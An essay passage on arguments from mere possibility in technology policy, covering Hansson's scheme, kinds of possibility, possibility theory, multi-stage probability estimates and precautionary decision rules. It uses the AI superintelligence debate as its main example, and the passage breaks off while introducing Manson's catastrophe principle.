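# Arguments from mere possibility and how far technology policy can rely on them

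## What an argument from mere possibility is

An argument from mere possibility concludes that we should or should not take an action only because it may have a certain consequence. People use such arguments most often about technologies that are new or not yet built, where both sides may have nothing to offer but possible consequences. Warnings of disaster and promises of a cure can both take this form.

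Recent debate about AI includes an example of each. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The organisers list "potential human extinction" among the concerns behind the statement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was one of the signatories in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A month earlier, Sam Altman (2025), chief executive of OpenAI, published a post called *Abundant Intelligence*. Altman wrote that maybe, with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI can work out how to cure cancer, or else provide a tutor for every student on earth. He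 added that nobody wants to have to choose between the two, "so let's go build".

Neither passage contains a probability. One is an argument for stopping AI development because it can lead to something terrible, and the other is an argument for speeding it up because it can lead to something wonderful.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson named this kind of reasoning. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on the nanotechnology debate, Hansson (2004) defined a mere possibility argument as one that draws its conclusion from the mere possibility that an option, behaviour or course of action will lead to, or be followed by, certain consequences. He set out two versions of the argument.

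| | Negative version | Positive version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of fact | A can lead to B | A can lead to B |
| Judgement of value | B should not be realized | B should be realized |
| Conclusion | So A should not be realized | So A should be realized |

The case for banning superintelligence uses the negative version, where A is superintelligence and B is human extinction. Altman uses the positive version to argue for building a very large amount of computing power (A), because it might lead to a cure for cancer (B).

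Neither version is deductively valid. Almost any powerful technology can lead to something good and also to something terrible, so the same A can satisfy the premises of both versions. If both were valid, true premises would imply that A both should and should not be realized. The organisers of the superintelligence statement avoid this contradiction by splitting A in two. They grant that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity" and aim the ban at superintelligence alone. This works only if the tools can deliver those benefits without superintelligence, a factual question that no argument from possibility can answer. In general, the conclusion follows only if something is added to the premises, which might be an estimate of likelihood, a comparison with what else could happen (Hansson's two tests serve this purpose), or a rule such as the precautionary principle, which permits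 or requires action against a serious harm before anyone has proven it.

The word "can" often obscures the difference between two inferences. The first goes from "it can happen" to "it will probably happen". Bare possibility doesn't support this inference. For example, a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row, but the chance is 1 in 1,024. *The Epoch of Incredulity* (2010), a contribution to a dispute in decision theory, argues more generally that possibilities of any kind have little to do with subjective probabilities (a person's degrees of belief), and that decision theorists should attend to the probabilities. The second inference goes from "it can happen" to "we should act". This can be sound even when the probability is low. For example, it makes sense to wear a seat belt on a short drive even though a crash is unlikely.

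Hansson's scheme contains only the inference from possibility to action, not from possibility to a forecast. People often talk past one another because they miss this distinction. "That is very unlikely" is a good answer to someone who has treated a possibility as a forecast, but often a poor one to someone who thinks the harm is serious enough to guard against even if it is improbable. Showing that a danger deserves precautions also does not show that it will happen.

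### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Engineers and regulators use risk analysis to judge dangerous technology. Hansson thinks it has little to contribute to these disputes when the technology does not exist yet, because analysts would lack information they need before they can start.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five technical uses of the word "risk", including the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. Professional risk analysts usually mean the probability of the event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as with a bet on a fair die. Under *uncertainty*, the decision-maker typically still knows the possible outcomes, but knows their probabilities only imprecisely or not at all. Hansson notes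 that, strictly speaking, nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty, and people who treat one as a decision under risk have chosen to simplify it.

*Great uncertainty* is worse, because more than the probabilities is missing. The decision-maker may not know which options exist, what they could lead to, whether the experts are reliable, or how to value the results. The first industrialists did not underrate the probability of global warming; the idea was not available to them. (Terms vary between authors. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, uses "deep uncertainty" for any case in which nobody can predict the outcomes probabilistically, whether or not anything else is missing.)

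The usual methods of estimating risk fail here because they need a design that can be broken into parts and some knowledge of how those parts behave. For example, if a cooling pump fails once in 100 demands and its backup, independently, also fails once in 100, the chance that both fail together is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Analysts of nuclear accidents work with far longer chains of events, but they need the same kind of information. The critics of nanotechnology whom Hansson had in mind worried about implants that control a person's behaviour and self-replicating systems that replace the human race. Nobody knew whether such devices were feasible or what they would look like. The critics had described them only by what they would do, so there were no parts to examine. Past experience was little help either, since the course of a technology depends on how people react to it through markets,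 politics and social custom.

Superintelligence is in much the same position. The organisers of the statement define it by what it would do better than humans and don't say how anyone would build it. By contrast, people can run an AI model already in service and count its failures.

In a later paper, *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011), Hansson went further and argued that risk analysis and technology assessment have failed to predict the effects of technological choices, and that decision-makers should stop trying to predict them and study alternative future developments instead. This sweeping conclusion applies better to choosing between unbuilt technologies than to inspecting a reactor.

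Enthusiasts for nanotechnology promised cheap solar energy and tiny devices that would clear arteries, and Hansson found these predictions uncertain for exactly the same reasons as the dire ones. He also observed that each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions clearly but played it down in its own. Everyday words help to hide this similarity. Hansson (2005) gives the example of rain, which is a "risk" to a tourist hoping for a sunny week and a "chance" to a farmer in a drought.

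Bayesians hold that a rational person gives every statement about the world some degree of belief, so probabilities are never missing. Hansson objects on practical grounds that human minds cannot manage so many connected probabilities, and that a cruder attitude such as "it is possible that this may happen" sometimes serves better. On Betz's reading, most Bayesian statisticians concede that every starting probability involves some subjective choice. So a person can give a coherent probability for extinction by superintelligence, but others may learn little from it beyond that person's opinion unless they have a separate reason to trust that person's judgement.

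### What "possible" can mean

The "can" in these arguments is also ambiguous because there are several kinds of possibility. Müller's *Branching in the landscape of possibilities* (2012) distinguishes them with examples, four of which matter here.

- *Logical possibility* requires only that a statement contain no contradiction in its logical form. "This thing is red all over and green all over" passes, since formal logic takes no account of what colour words mean. Anyone who does know what they mean can see that there is no such thing.
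- *Physical possibility* is compatibility with the laws of nature. A traveller could cross the Atlantic in an hour without breaking any of them, though nobody has the technology.
- *Epistemic possibility* is compatibility with everything that a given person knows. A father hopes that his daughter will lead a happy life. Even if her future were already fixed, he does not know it, and so for him both a happy and an unhappy life remain possible.
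- *Real possibility* is what the world itself leaves open at a particular moment. A man walking in the rain could have taken his umbrella, which was on the hatstand when he left the house.

Müller models real possibility with a tree. The trunk is the settled past, and the branches are the courses that events can still take. Something is really possible at a given moment if it happens on at least one branch that passes through that moment. Branches drop away as time goes on. A man caught in the rain could have taken an umbrella before he went out, but once he is wet he no longer can. Whatever is really possible is also physically and logically possible, but something can be physically possible without being really possible. For example, physics allows two spheres of solid gold, each the size of the Moon, to collide at 517 metres per second, but the opportunity may never arise in the actual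 universe.

People discussing future technology easily confuse one kind of possibility with another. *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture, often taken as the starting point of nanotechnology, in which he said that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". This is a claim of physical possibility, which Feynman qualified with "as far as I can see". Whether engineers could ever build the machinery and whether the world was on any path towards it are two further questions.

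"We cannot rule it out" is a claim of epistemic possibility. For example, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would end in catastrophe, write in *The Problem* (2024) that they "would be uncomfortable ruling out the possibility" of AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Read literally, this describes what MIRI knows. It could become false if somebody found a decisive obstacle, even though nothing about AI itself had changed. In the same sentence, the staff add that they would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Moderate surprise is a rough degree of belief, and it commits them to much more than the refusal to rule something out.

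The less people know, the more is epistemically possible for them. A person who knows no engineering can rule out almost nothing. "We cannot rule it out" therefore carries weight only in proportion to how much the speakers know and how hard they have tried to rule it out. Betz uses "verify" to mean showing that a possibility is consistent with background knowledge, and "falsify" to mean showing that it is false given that knowledge. Many possibilities in technology debates have been neither verified nor falsified in these senses.

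Betz argues that nobody can assess what is really possible without going through present knowledge. Someone who says that an event is really possible is claiming that it is consistent with present knowledge and that this knowledge includes everything that can be known about the event. The second claim is very hard to defend for a technology that nobody has built. Most honest claims about what such a technology "can" do, including the hopeful ones, are therefore epistemic.

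### Strong and weak arguments of the same form

Some arguments from mere possibility are still good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it can be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down. The "can" here is purely epistemic, since the chamber already either holds a cartridge or does not.

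Hansson's contrasting case concerns research on nanodevices that would carry a drug to its target organ and release it there. An opponent wants the research stopped because the devices may turn out to be severely toxic in ways that doctors discover only after many years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive because the devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

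The warning about the pistol is stronger than the one about the nanodevice because only a moment's amusement weighs against it. This is so even though late toxicity in a new kind of drug carrier is, if anything, more probable than a cartridge in a pistol fresh off the production line. Let *p* be the probability that the pistol is loaded, *L* the loss if it is, and *g* the amusement of pulling the trigger. The visitor should stop whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. Since the possible loss is death, practically any *p* above zero is enough, and he can decide without knowing the number. For the nanodevice, the expected harm must be weighed against the probability of better cures times their value. That decision depends on the size of each, which cannot be learned from the mere statement that harm "can" occur. A Bayesian could fairly say that the pistol case was an ordinary calculation of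 probability and loss all along. That seems right, but Hansson's point still holds, since the warning was sufficient before anyone did the calculation.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* uses a companion example to explain why such warnings are useful even to well-informed people. A man looking for mislaid ammunition opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is unloaded. Someone then points the revolver at his head and asks whether he minds if they pull the trigger. Hansson thinks it reasonable for him to refuse and start talking about uncertainty. People can't keep every doubt open, so they treat many uncertain beliefs as settled, but they have reason to reopen them when the stakes rise.

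The best response to a challenged "can" is often to replace it with something more definite, such as a frequency. In a short dialogue of Hansson's, one speaker urges another to give up smoking because cigarettes can kill. The smoker replies that thousands of things could kill him, that newspapers have lately said so of eggs, meat and milk, and that he cannot give up all of them. This is quite a good answer to an argument from mere possibility, because "can" alone does not distinguish cigarettes from eggs. The first speaker then says that the dangers of these foods are all quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking. The argument no longer rests on mere possibility, so the comparison with eggs fails.

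This repair requires cases to count, as there are with smokers. Hansson thought it was often unavailable for nanotechnology. Participants in the AI debate attempt something like it when they quote figures such as Hinton's estimate, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives as a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. That figure is one well-informed man's degree of belief. Unlike the number in the dialogue, it can't be based on a count of past cases, because there have been no superintelligences.

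## Why "it can happen" does not show that it is likely

Knowing that something can happen does not establish a useful minimum for its probability. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) gives the example of rain, which is always possible at a given place although its probability may be anywhere from zero to one. When there are no past cases to count, people sometimes make the mistake of inferring a probability from possibility alone. They reason that if superintelligence can wipe out humanity, the chance must be at least a few per cent. An investor makes the same mistake by assuming that a technology which can cure cancer has a decent chance of doing so.

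Even if anything possible deserves a probability above zero, as a Bayesian might insist, that probability could be one in a trillion. Dividing the probability evenly between the options doesn't help either, because the result depends on how the options are listed. Someone who knows nothing about superintelligence would give extinction a probability of one half if they listed the options as "extinction" and "no extinction", but one third if they listed them as extinction, stagnation and prosperity.

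### Possibility theory

Possibility theory, a mathematical framework for reasoning with incomplete information, makes this point precise. The economist G. L. S. Shackle developed an early version in the mid-twentieth century based on degrees of surprise. In his version, the more an event would surprise you, the less possible it is for you. *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) named the theory, and the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it further.

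In *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, Dubois and Prade (2015) begin by listing the states the world might be in, exactly one of which is actual. They give each state a degree of possibility between 0 (ruled out) and 1 (fully possible). At least one state must get a 1, because something has to be the case. These degrees determine two numbers for any event A.

- The *possibility* of A, written Π(A), is the highest degree among the states in which A happens. The possibility of "A or B" is therefore the larger of Π(A) and Π(B).
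- The *necessity* of A, written N(A), is 1 − Π(not A). It rises above zero only when something counts against A's failing to happen.

The probability of A lies between the two: N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A).

Suppose an engineer is assessing a new kind of storage tank. She gives "no leak" a degree of possibility of 1, "small leak" 0.6 and "large leak" 0.1. The possibility of some leak is then 0.6. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of no leak, which is 0, so the probability of a leak may be anything from 0 to 0.6. If she then finds corrosion in a prototype, she might lower "no leak" to 0.3 and raise "small leak" to 1. The necessity of a leak becomes 0.7, so its probability must be at least 0.7. This minimum comes from evidence against the tank staying sound, and further arguments that leaks are possible could not have supplied it.

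People who argue from mere possibility about an unbuilt technology usually know less than the engineer did before she found the corrosion. For them, disaster and its absence are both fully possible, so each has a necessity of zero and a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. Dubois and Prade conclude in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications* that if the only information is that an event is possible to at least some degree, the least committal state of knowledge that fits it is total ignorance, so someone who had not already ruled the event out learns nothing from hearing that it is possible.

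Some uses of "can" convey more than mere possibility. A doctor who says that a pill can cause rashes, after seeing three patients develop one, is reporting evidence. Dubois and Prade use a separate measure, guaranteed possibility, for this kind of support. Such evidence still does not show how common the rash is, since the three patients may have been among ten who took the pill or among a million. Other uses of "can" describe what someone is able to do, as in Zadeh's example of how many eggs Hans can eat for breakfast. Hans may be able to eat four easily and never do it. Similarly, a laboratory that proves a weapon feasible has not shown that anyone will build one.

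### Chains of steps

Two things can each be possible without being possible together. A single coin toss can land heads or tails, but not both. Altman's cure for cancer and tutor for every student are a less obvious example. He said we might have to choose between them. In possibility theory, the degree of possibility of "A and B" is never higher than the smaller of the two separate degrees, and it can be zero even when both of those are 1.

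Most scenarios of disaster or rescue need several things to happen in turn. To show that such a scenario is even possible, one has to show that each step is possible given the steps before it. Under the chain rule in Dubois and Prade's *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, the possibility of the whole scenario is the product of the possibilities of its steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. (A version of the theory that only ranks possibilities uses the smallest instead of the product.) If every step is fully possible, the product is 1, however many steps there are. A reader who checks each step and finds nothing impossible can rightly conclude that the scenario is possible.

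Probabilities multiply in the same way, but they are usually below 1, so they shrink. The table gives the probability that every step happens.

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

A story can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. If each of six steps has a probability of 0.8, the whole story has a probability of 0.26. With even odds at each step, the probability is 0.016, or 1 in 64. Six equally likely steps each need a probability of about 0.89 for the whole story to be more likely than not. The same arithmetic applies to hopeful stories. Before a computer-designed cancer drug saves anyone, the system has to find a candidate, the drug has to prove safe and then effective in trials, a regulator has to approve it, a company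 has to manufacture it, and patients have to receive it.

### When splitting makes the estimate too low

Some people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by splitting the scenario into stages. Critics object that this method can make the estimate far too low, and they call the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

The most serious version of the mistake is to forget the words "given the earlier ones". Steps often share causes. In the earlier example of a cooling pump and its backup, the chance of both failing was 1 in 10,000 only because they failed independently. If whatever stops the first pump also stops the backup one time in ten, the chance is 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The error grows with more steps. Suppose six steps each have a probability of 0.5 when considered alone, but once the first has happened, the probability of each later one rises to 0.9. The probability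 of all six is then 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.30. An analyst who multiplies the six separate figures gets 0.016, which is about nineteen times too low.

Dependence between steps can raise or lower the chance that all of them happen. If we know only that each of six steps has a probability of 0.8 taken alone, the chance that all six happen may be anything from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the steps always fail together, and 0 if every attempt includes at least one failure. That second case is possible because six failure rates of 20 per cent add up to more than 100 per cent.

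The analyst also decides how many steps there are. They can split a step with a probability of 0.9 in two, but each part then needs a probability of about 0.95 for the product to stay at 0.9. Analysts who are reluctant to assign a probability above 0.9 will get 0.81 instead, and the scenario will look less likely each time they describe it in more detail. They may also list a step as necessary when the scenario could happen without it.

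The American reactor safety study WASH-1400 predicted in 1975 that core damage would occur once in 20,000 reactor years. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, counts ten such accidents in about 15,000 reactor years, or 1 in 1,500, some thirteen times the predicted rate. This is weak evidence against estimating an accident's probability by splitting it into component failures, because the count includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design outside the American study, and the analysts may have misjudged single components.

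The objection is a good reason to check every conditional probability, and sometimes to raise an estimate a great deal, but it doesn't establish a minimum probability. Someone who rejects 0.016 as too low still needs evidence for a higher estimate.

### Many routes to the same outcome

A better reply to a low estimate for one scenario is that many others may lead to the same outcome. If twenty independent scenarios would each lead to a disaster, and each has a 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the chance of at least one is about 33 per cent. Even if each scenario requires six steps, each with even odds, the chance that at least one of the twenty happens is about 27 per cent. Showing that each scenario is improbable therefore does not show that the outcome is improbable.

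The chance that at least one of the twenty routes happens depends on how they are related. It is 40 per cent if no two can happen together, and 2 per cent if they all happen in exactly the same circumstances. Suppose that every route depends on one shared condition with a probability of 0.1, such as engineers managing to build the technology at all, and that each route then independently has a 20 per cent chance. Each route still has a 2 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the routes were fully independent. Adding more routes that depend on the same condition could not raise it above 10 per cent.

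A long list also matters less when one item is much more likely than the rest. Adding a route with a chance of 1 in 10 million to one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 barely changes the total. As Dubois and Prade point out, the arithmetic of very rare events therefore resembles the rule in possibility theory that "A or B" is only as possible as the more possible of the two.

Additional routes to an outcome make it more likely only if they each have some probability. Twenty routes that are merely possible show only that the outcome is possible, and one route is enough to show that. This matters because it is easy to think of more routes.

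### An unlimited supply of possibilities

Hansson considers it a major problem that the supply of mere possibility arguments is unlimited. Causes and effects are so tangled that someone can link almost any action to an extreme consequence, good or bad. Nearly anything we do might set off a social conflict that ends in war, but so might doing something else or doing nothing. Hansson would leave such background uncertainty out of most decisions, unless there is some reason to find war more credible under one option than another.

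Possibilities are unlimited, so every debate considers only a selection of them. Hansson names two fallacies that can result. The first is to reason only from possibilities that someone has already formulated. A committee on nanotechnology might spend its meetings on self-replicating machines because novelists and campaigners have described them vividly, and never ask what ordinary nanoparticles do in sewage. Even fair-minded members could make this mistake. The second is to focus on possibilities that support what one already thinks and neglect those that count against it. An opponent of nanotechnology who considers only its dangers does this, as does an enthusiast who considers only the cures it might bring.

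When a campaign publishes many scenarios, they end up in other people's lists, and even an unbiased reader may pick up the campaign's bias. The length of a published list of dangers or benefits is therefore poor evidence about a technology, because it depends heavily on how many people have had reason to write them down.

### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats the lack of proof for a claim as proof of its opposite. Someone makes this kind of argument by concluding that a technology is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe, or that it is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. In possibility theory, a claim with no evidence for it has a necessity of zero, so a person who knows nothing about the technology gives both safety and danger a necessity of zero. A single probability cannot represent this, because giving danger a probability of zero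 means giving safety a probability of one. Using possibility and necessity together, a person can record that there is no evidence for a claim without implying that there is evidence against it.

Dubois and Prade use two opposite conventions for deciding what is possible. When they represent somebody's general knowledge, they rule out a hypothesis only if it is known to be impossible. When they represent statistical data, they assume that anything absent from the data is impossible. Alarmists misuse the first convention when they treat "not ruled out" as "likely", and people offering reassurance misuse the second when they apply it where there is little data.

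Finding no evidence of harm can be good evidence of safety if the search was thorough. Suppose a chemical has a 10 per cent chance of being toxic, and a test detects nine in ten toxic chemicals and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance of toxicity to about 1 per cent. If the test detects only one in ten, a clean result can still be described as "no evidence of harm", but the chance of toxicity is about 9 per cent.

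Even a careful search can miss a harm that resembles something common. If a chemical gives an otherwise unknown disease to 0.5 per cent of the people exposed to it, doctors following 1,000 of them would expect five cases and would probably notice them. If it raises the rate of a common disease from 10 to 10.5 per cent, they would expect 105 cases instead of 100. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so they would probably miss the five extra cases.

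One reassuring version of the argument holds that no action should be taken against X because there is no scientific proof that X is dangerous. In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) calls this the *proof-seeking fallacy*. He argues that science and safety call for different standards of proof. Scientists worry most about announcing an effect that does not exist, so they demand strong evidence. In managing risk, it is often worse to miss a real effect, such as the toxicity of a chemical that people handle every day. Waiting for full scientific proof would leave them exposed.

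This does not justify acting on every mere possibility. Hansson's example concerns a substance with "fairly strong indications" of high toxicity, which is much more than "it can be toxic". Evidence can fall anywhere between mere possibility and proof, but people on both sides of a technology debate tend to talk as if only those two existed.

Hansson's *delay fallacy* is closely related. Someone who commits it argues that we should not make a decision about X now because we will know more about X if we wait. That premise is true at every stage, so the argument can postpone a decision forever. Like the argument that an action might lead to war, it is flawed because it applies equally well whatever the facts are. Meanwhile the problem may get worse, and new research may uncover new uncertainties instead of settling old ones. Hansson has in mind delays to measures that reduce a risk, but the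 same reasoning could keep a useful medicine off the market indefinitely. Waiting makes sense when a particular result is due soon and could change the decision, and when the delay would do little harm.

### Dangers without a number

It is also a mistake to consider only those dangers that have a probability attached. In *From the casino to the jungle*, Hansson (2009) describes a closely related error, the *tuxedo fallacy*, in which analysts proceed as if they had reasonably reliable probabilities for all the outcomes, like gamblers at a roulette table. The economist John Maynard Keynes contrasted roulette with matters about which "we simply do not know," such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time.

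The error can arise when analysts add up expected losses. Suppose a safety report lists four hazards of a new plant. Three have expected losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 deaths a year, and nobody can estimate the fourth. If the analysts leave the fourth line blank, they get a total of 0.6, the same as if the fourth hazard were impossible. Inventing a figure would hide the gap just as well. If they can at least argue that the fourth hazard would cause between 0 and 5 deaths a year, they can report a total between 0.6 and 5.6 and show readers that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the fourth hazard.

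Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on severe uncertainty, suggest that people often ignore such hazards, particularly when developing technology, because exact methods handle them badly. They add that many technological disasters come from extremely unlikely scenarios that designers had ruled out. They do not say how many, and even a complete list of disasters would omit the unlikely scenarios that designers rightly ignored.

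Engineers have long had ways to guard against dangers that they cannot quantify. They build a beam to carry several times the load they expect, or put several independent barriers between a hazardous substance and the public. The extra strength helps against bad steel, a mistake in the calculations or a load that nobody thought of, and the engineer need not know the probability of any of them. Hansson argues that these practices handle uncertainty better than probabilistic risk analysis does, though he would keep the analysis as one tool among several. Safety margins and extra barriers cost money, and an engineer needs at least a rough idea of the load before multiplying it. When people can describe a technology only by what it would do, nobody yet knows where to add the safety margin.

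## When a possible disaster is reason enough to act

The visitor to the arms factory could put the pistol down without estimating anything, because he gave up almost nothing by doing so. Giving up a new medicine or a source of energy is a much greater loss, so it helps to work out how probable the disaster would have to be to outweigh the benefit.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an action gains 10 units if it goes well and loses 10,000 if it ends in disaster. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected value of the action (the value of each outcome times its probability, added up) is (1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 10,000. This is zero when *p* is 10/10,010, or just under 0.001. Anyone who goes by expected value should act if *p* is lower than that and refrain if it is higher. For a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the break-even probability is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

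Using this doesn't require knowing *p* exactly. The action is worth taking if an engineer can show that the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 100,000, and not worth taking if a critic can show that it is at least 1 in 100. Showing only that a disaster can happen doesn't establish either bound.

A matching rule applies to precautions. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and has probability *e* of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen. It is worth taking if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *c*, so its break-even probability is *c*/(*e* × *L*). The table applies this rule to a disaster that would cost 10,000.

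| Precaution | Cost | Chance that it works | Worth taking if the disaster is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Redesign | 50 | 0.8 | 1 in 160 |
| Ban | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 should pay for the inspection but turn down the redesign and the ban. More expensive precautions need stronger evidence, even when the disaster is the same. Two people who disagree about whether "precaution" is justified may both be right if one means an inspection and the other means a ban. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) distinguish four meanings of the word: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and arranging in advance to repair it. They add that even abstaining has drawbacks.

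A precaution that looks cheap may still be justified only if the disaster it guards against is fairly probable. Gardiner (2004), a survey of the ethics of climate change, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate from the 1990s that cutting emissions would cost 2 per cent of national income for ever. Schelling thought nobody would notice, because Americans would double their income by 2062 instead of 2060. Suppose the policy would certainly prevent a climate disaster that would otherwise cost half of all income for ever. Leaving aside the smaller harms the policy would also prevent, the disaster would need a probability above 4 per cent to justify it, or above 8 per cent if the policy worked only half the time. The bare possibility of disaster would not have been enough, so advocates of the policy had to rely on what climate scientists knew about the likely effects of warming.

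Waiting is sometimes better even when the probability of disaster is below break-even. If the action that gains 10 or loses 10,000 has a 0.0008 chance of disaster, acting at once has an expected value of about 2. If a study could reveal whether the disaster was coming, doing it first and acting only on a good result would have an expected value of about 9, even after subtracting 1 for the study. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces this idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued in 1974 that reversible options deserve extra value when we expect to learn more. This doesn't always favour holding back. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so the effects of delaying emissions cuts are hard to reverse too.

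One might object that maximising expected value accepts too much risk when the stakes are high. Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that reasonable people can give extra weight to the worse outcomes. She imagines someone choosing between music school, with a 10 per cent chance of a career worth 10, and law school, with a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1. Failure is worth nothing in either case. Music school has a slightly higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99. But a cautious person might square the chance of success before multiplying, which gives law school 0.98 and music school only 0.1.

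Buchak offers this as an alternative to the precautionary principle that still takes the downsides of precautions into account. For the gain of 10 and the loss of 10,000, her squaring rule lowers the break-even probability of disaster from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. So a degree of caution that completely changes the choice of career only halves the break-even probability here. A person who wants to refuse the action when the chance of disaster is 1 in a million needs another reason.

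### Rules that need no probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for cases where nobody can estimate, even roughly, how probable a disaster is. These rules use only the values of the outcomes. The best known is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. People often treat it as a precise version of the precautionary principle.

Hansson's nanodevices carry a drug to its target organ but may turn out to be toxic after many years. Suppose a regulator has three options, with these invented values.

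| Option | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve for all patients | 100 | −1,000 |
| Approve only for patients with no other treatment | 30 | −20 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects rejection because its worst case is 0, compared with −20 for the limited approval. It would still select rejection if the limited approval could save 30,000 units instead of 30, or if the approval's worst case were −1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example of this problem. One option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option, although choosing the second risks losing only 1 unit for the chance of gaining 8.

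The *Hurwicz criterion* also uses the best case. As *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* describes it, the decision-maker picks a number β between 0 and 1, multiplies the best case by β and the worst case by 1 − β, and adds the two. With β at 0.5, full approval scores −450, limited approval 5 and rejection 0, so limited approval wins. Rejection wins if β is below 0.4, and full approval wins only if β is above about 0.93. A weakness is that β reflects the decision-maker's temperament rather than any fact about the drug, so two regulators with the same information can pick different values, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

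Stephen Gardiner took a different approach in 2006. He kept maximin but, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, restricted it to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
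- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner called the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Buying insurance is his everyday example.

In the nanodevice case, these conditions don't support rejection. Patients with no other treatment care a great deal about gaining more than nothing, so the second condition isn't met. A worst case of −20 is bad but hardly unacceptable, so the third isn't met either. The conditions may support limited approval over full approval, because the worst case of full approval is unacceptable and the extra patients it would reach already have other treatments, so they may have little to gain.

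This leaves the fourth condition, which a mere possibility argument can't satisfy on its own. To show that late toxicity is realistic, someone would have to point to evidence, such as similar particles building up in the liver. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, cites a version of the precautionary principle that has a similar requirement. It applies when there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe. Showing such a mechanism takes more than saying that a catastrophe can happen, but it doesn't require a probability.

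Greg Bognar argued that Gardiner's proposal is redundant, because someone who treats all outcomes as equally probable and maximizes expected value will reach the same verdicts wherever its conditions hold. Equal probabilities do favour limited approval in the nanodevice example, but they depend on how one lists the outcomes, so they are a weak foundation for a general rule. *There is no core to precaution* objects instead that no single rule could capture what careful people do. Its examples come from navigation, where sailors and pilots rely on various precautionary practices that nobody can rank as stronger or weaker.

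People who agree on values and on the need for caution can still disagree about what caution requires. Hansson described a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate may save it, but will harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. One group of scientists thinks the treatment will save the lake, a second thinks the lake will recover by itself, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does.

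| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin leads to doing nothing, because the worst result of doing nothing, −12, is better than the treatment's worst, −17. Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each result with the best achievable in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could lose 7 units that the treatment would have saved, while adding iron acetate could waste at most 5, so minimax regret leads to treatment. Hansson considered maximin the more precautionary of the two. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. This case would not meet Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, because the minimum it guarantees is a dead lake.

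### When the precaution could also be a disaster

The simplest rule for acting on a mere possibility is what the philosopher Neil Manson called the *catastrophe principle*. Under this principle, if an activity might, for all we know, lead to catastrophe, we should take precautions against it. Manson rejected it in 2002 by comparing it with Pascal's wager.

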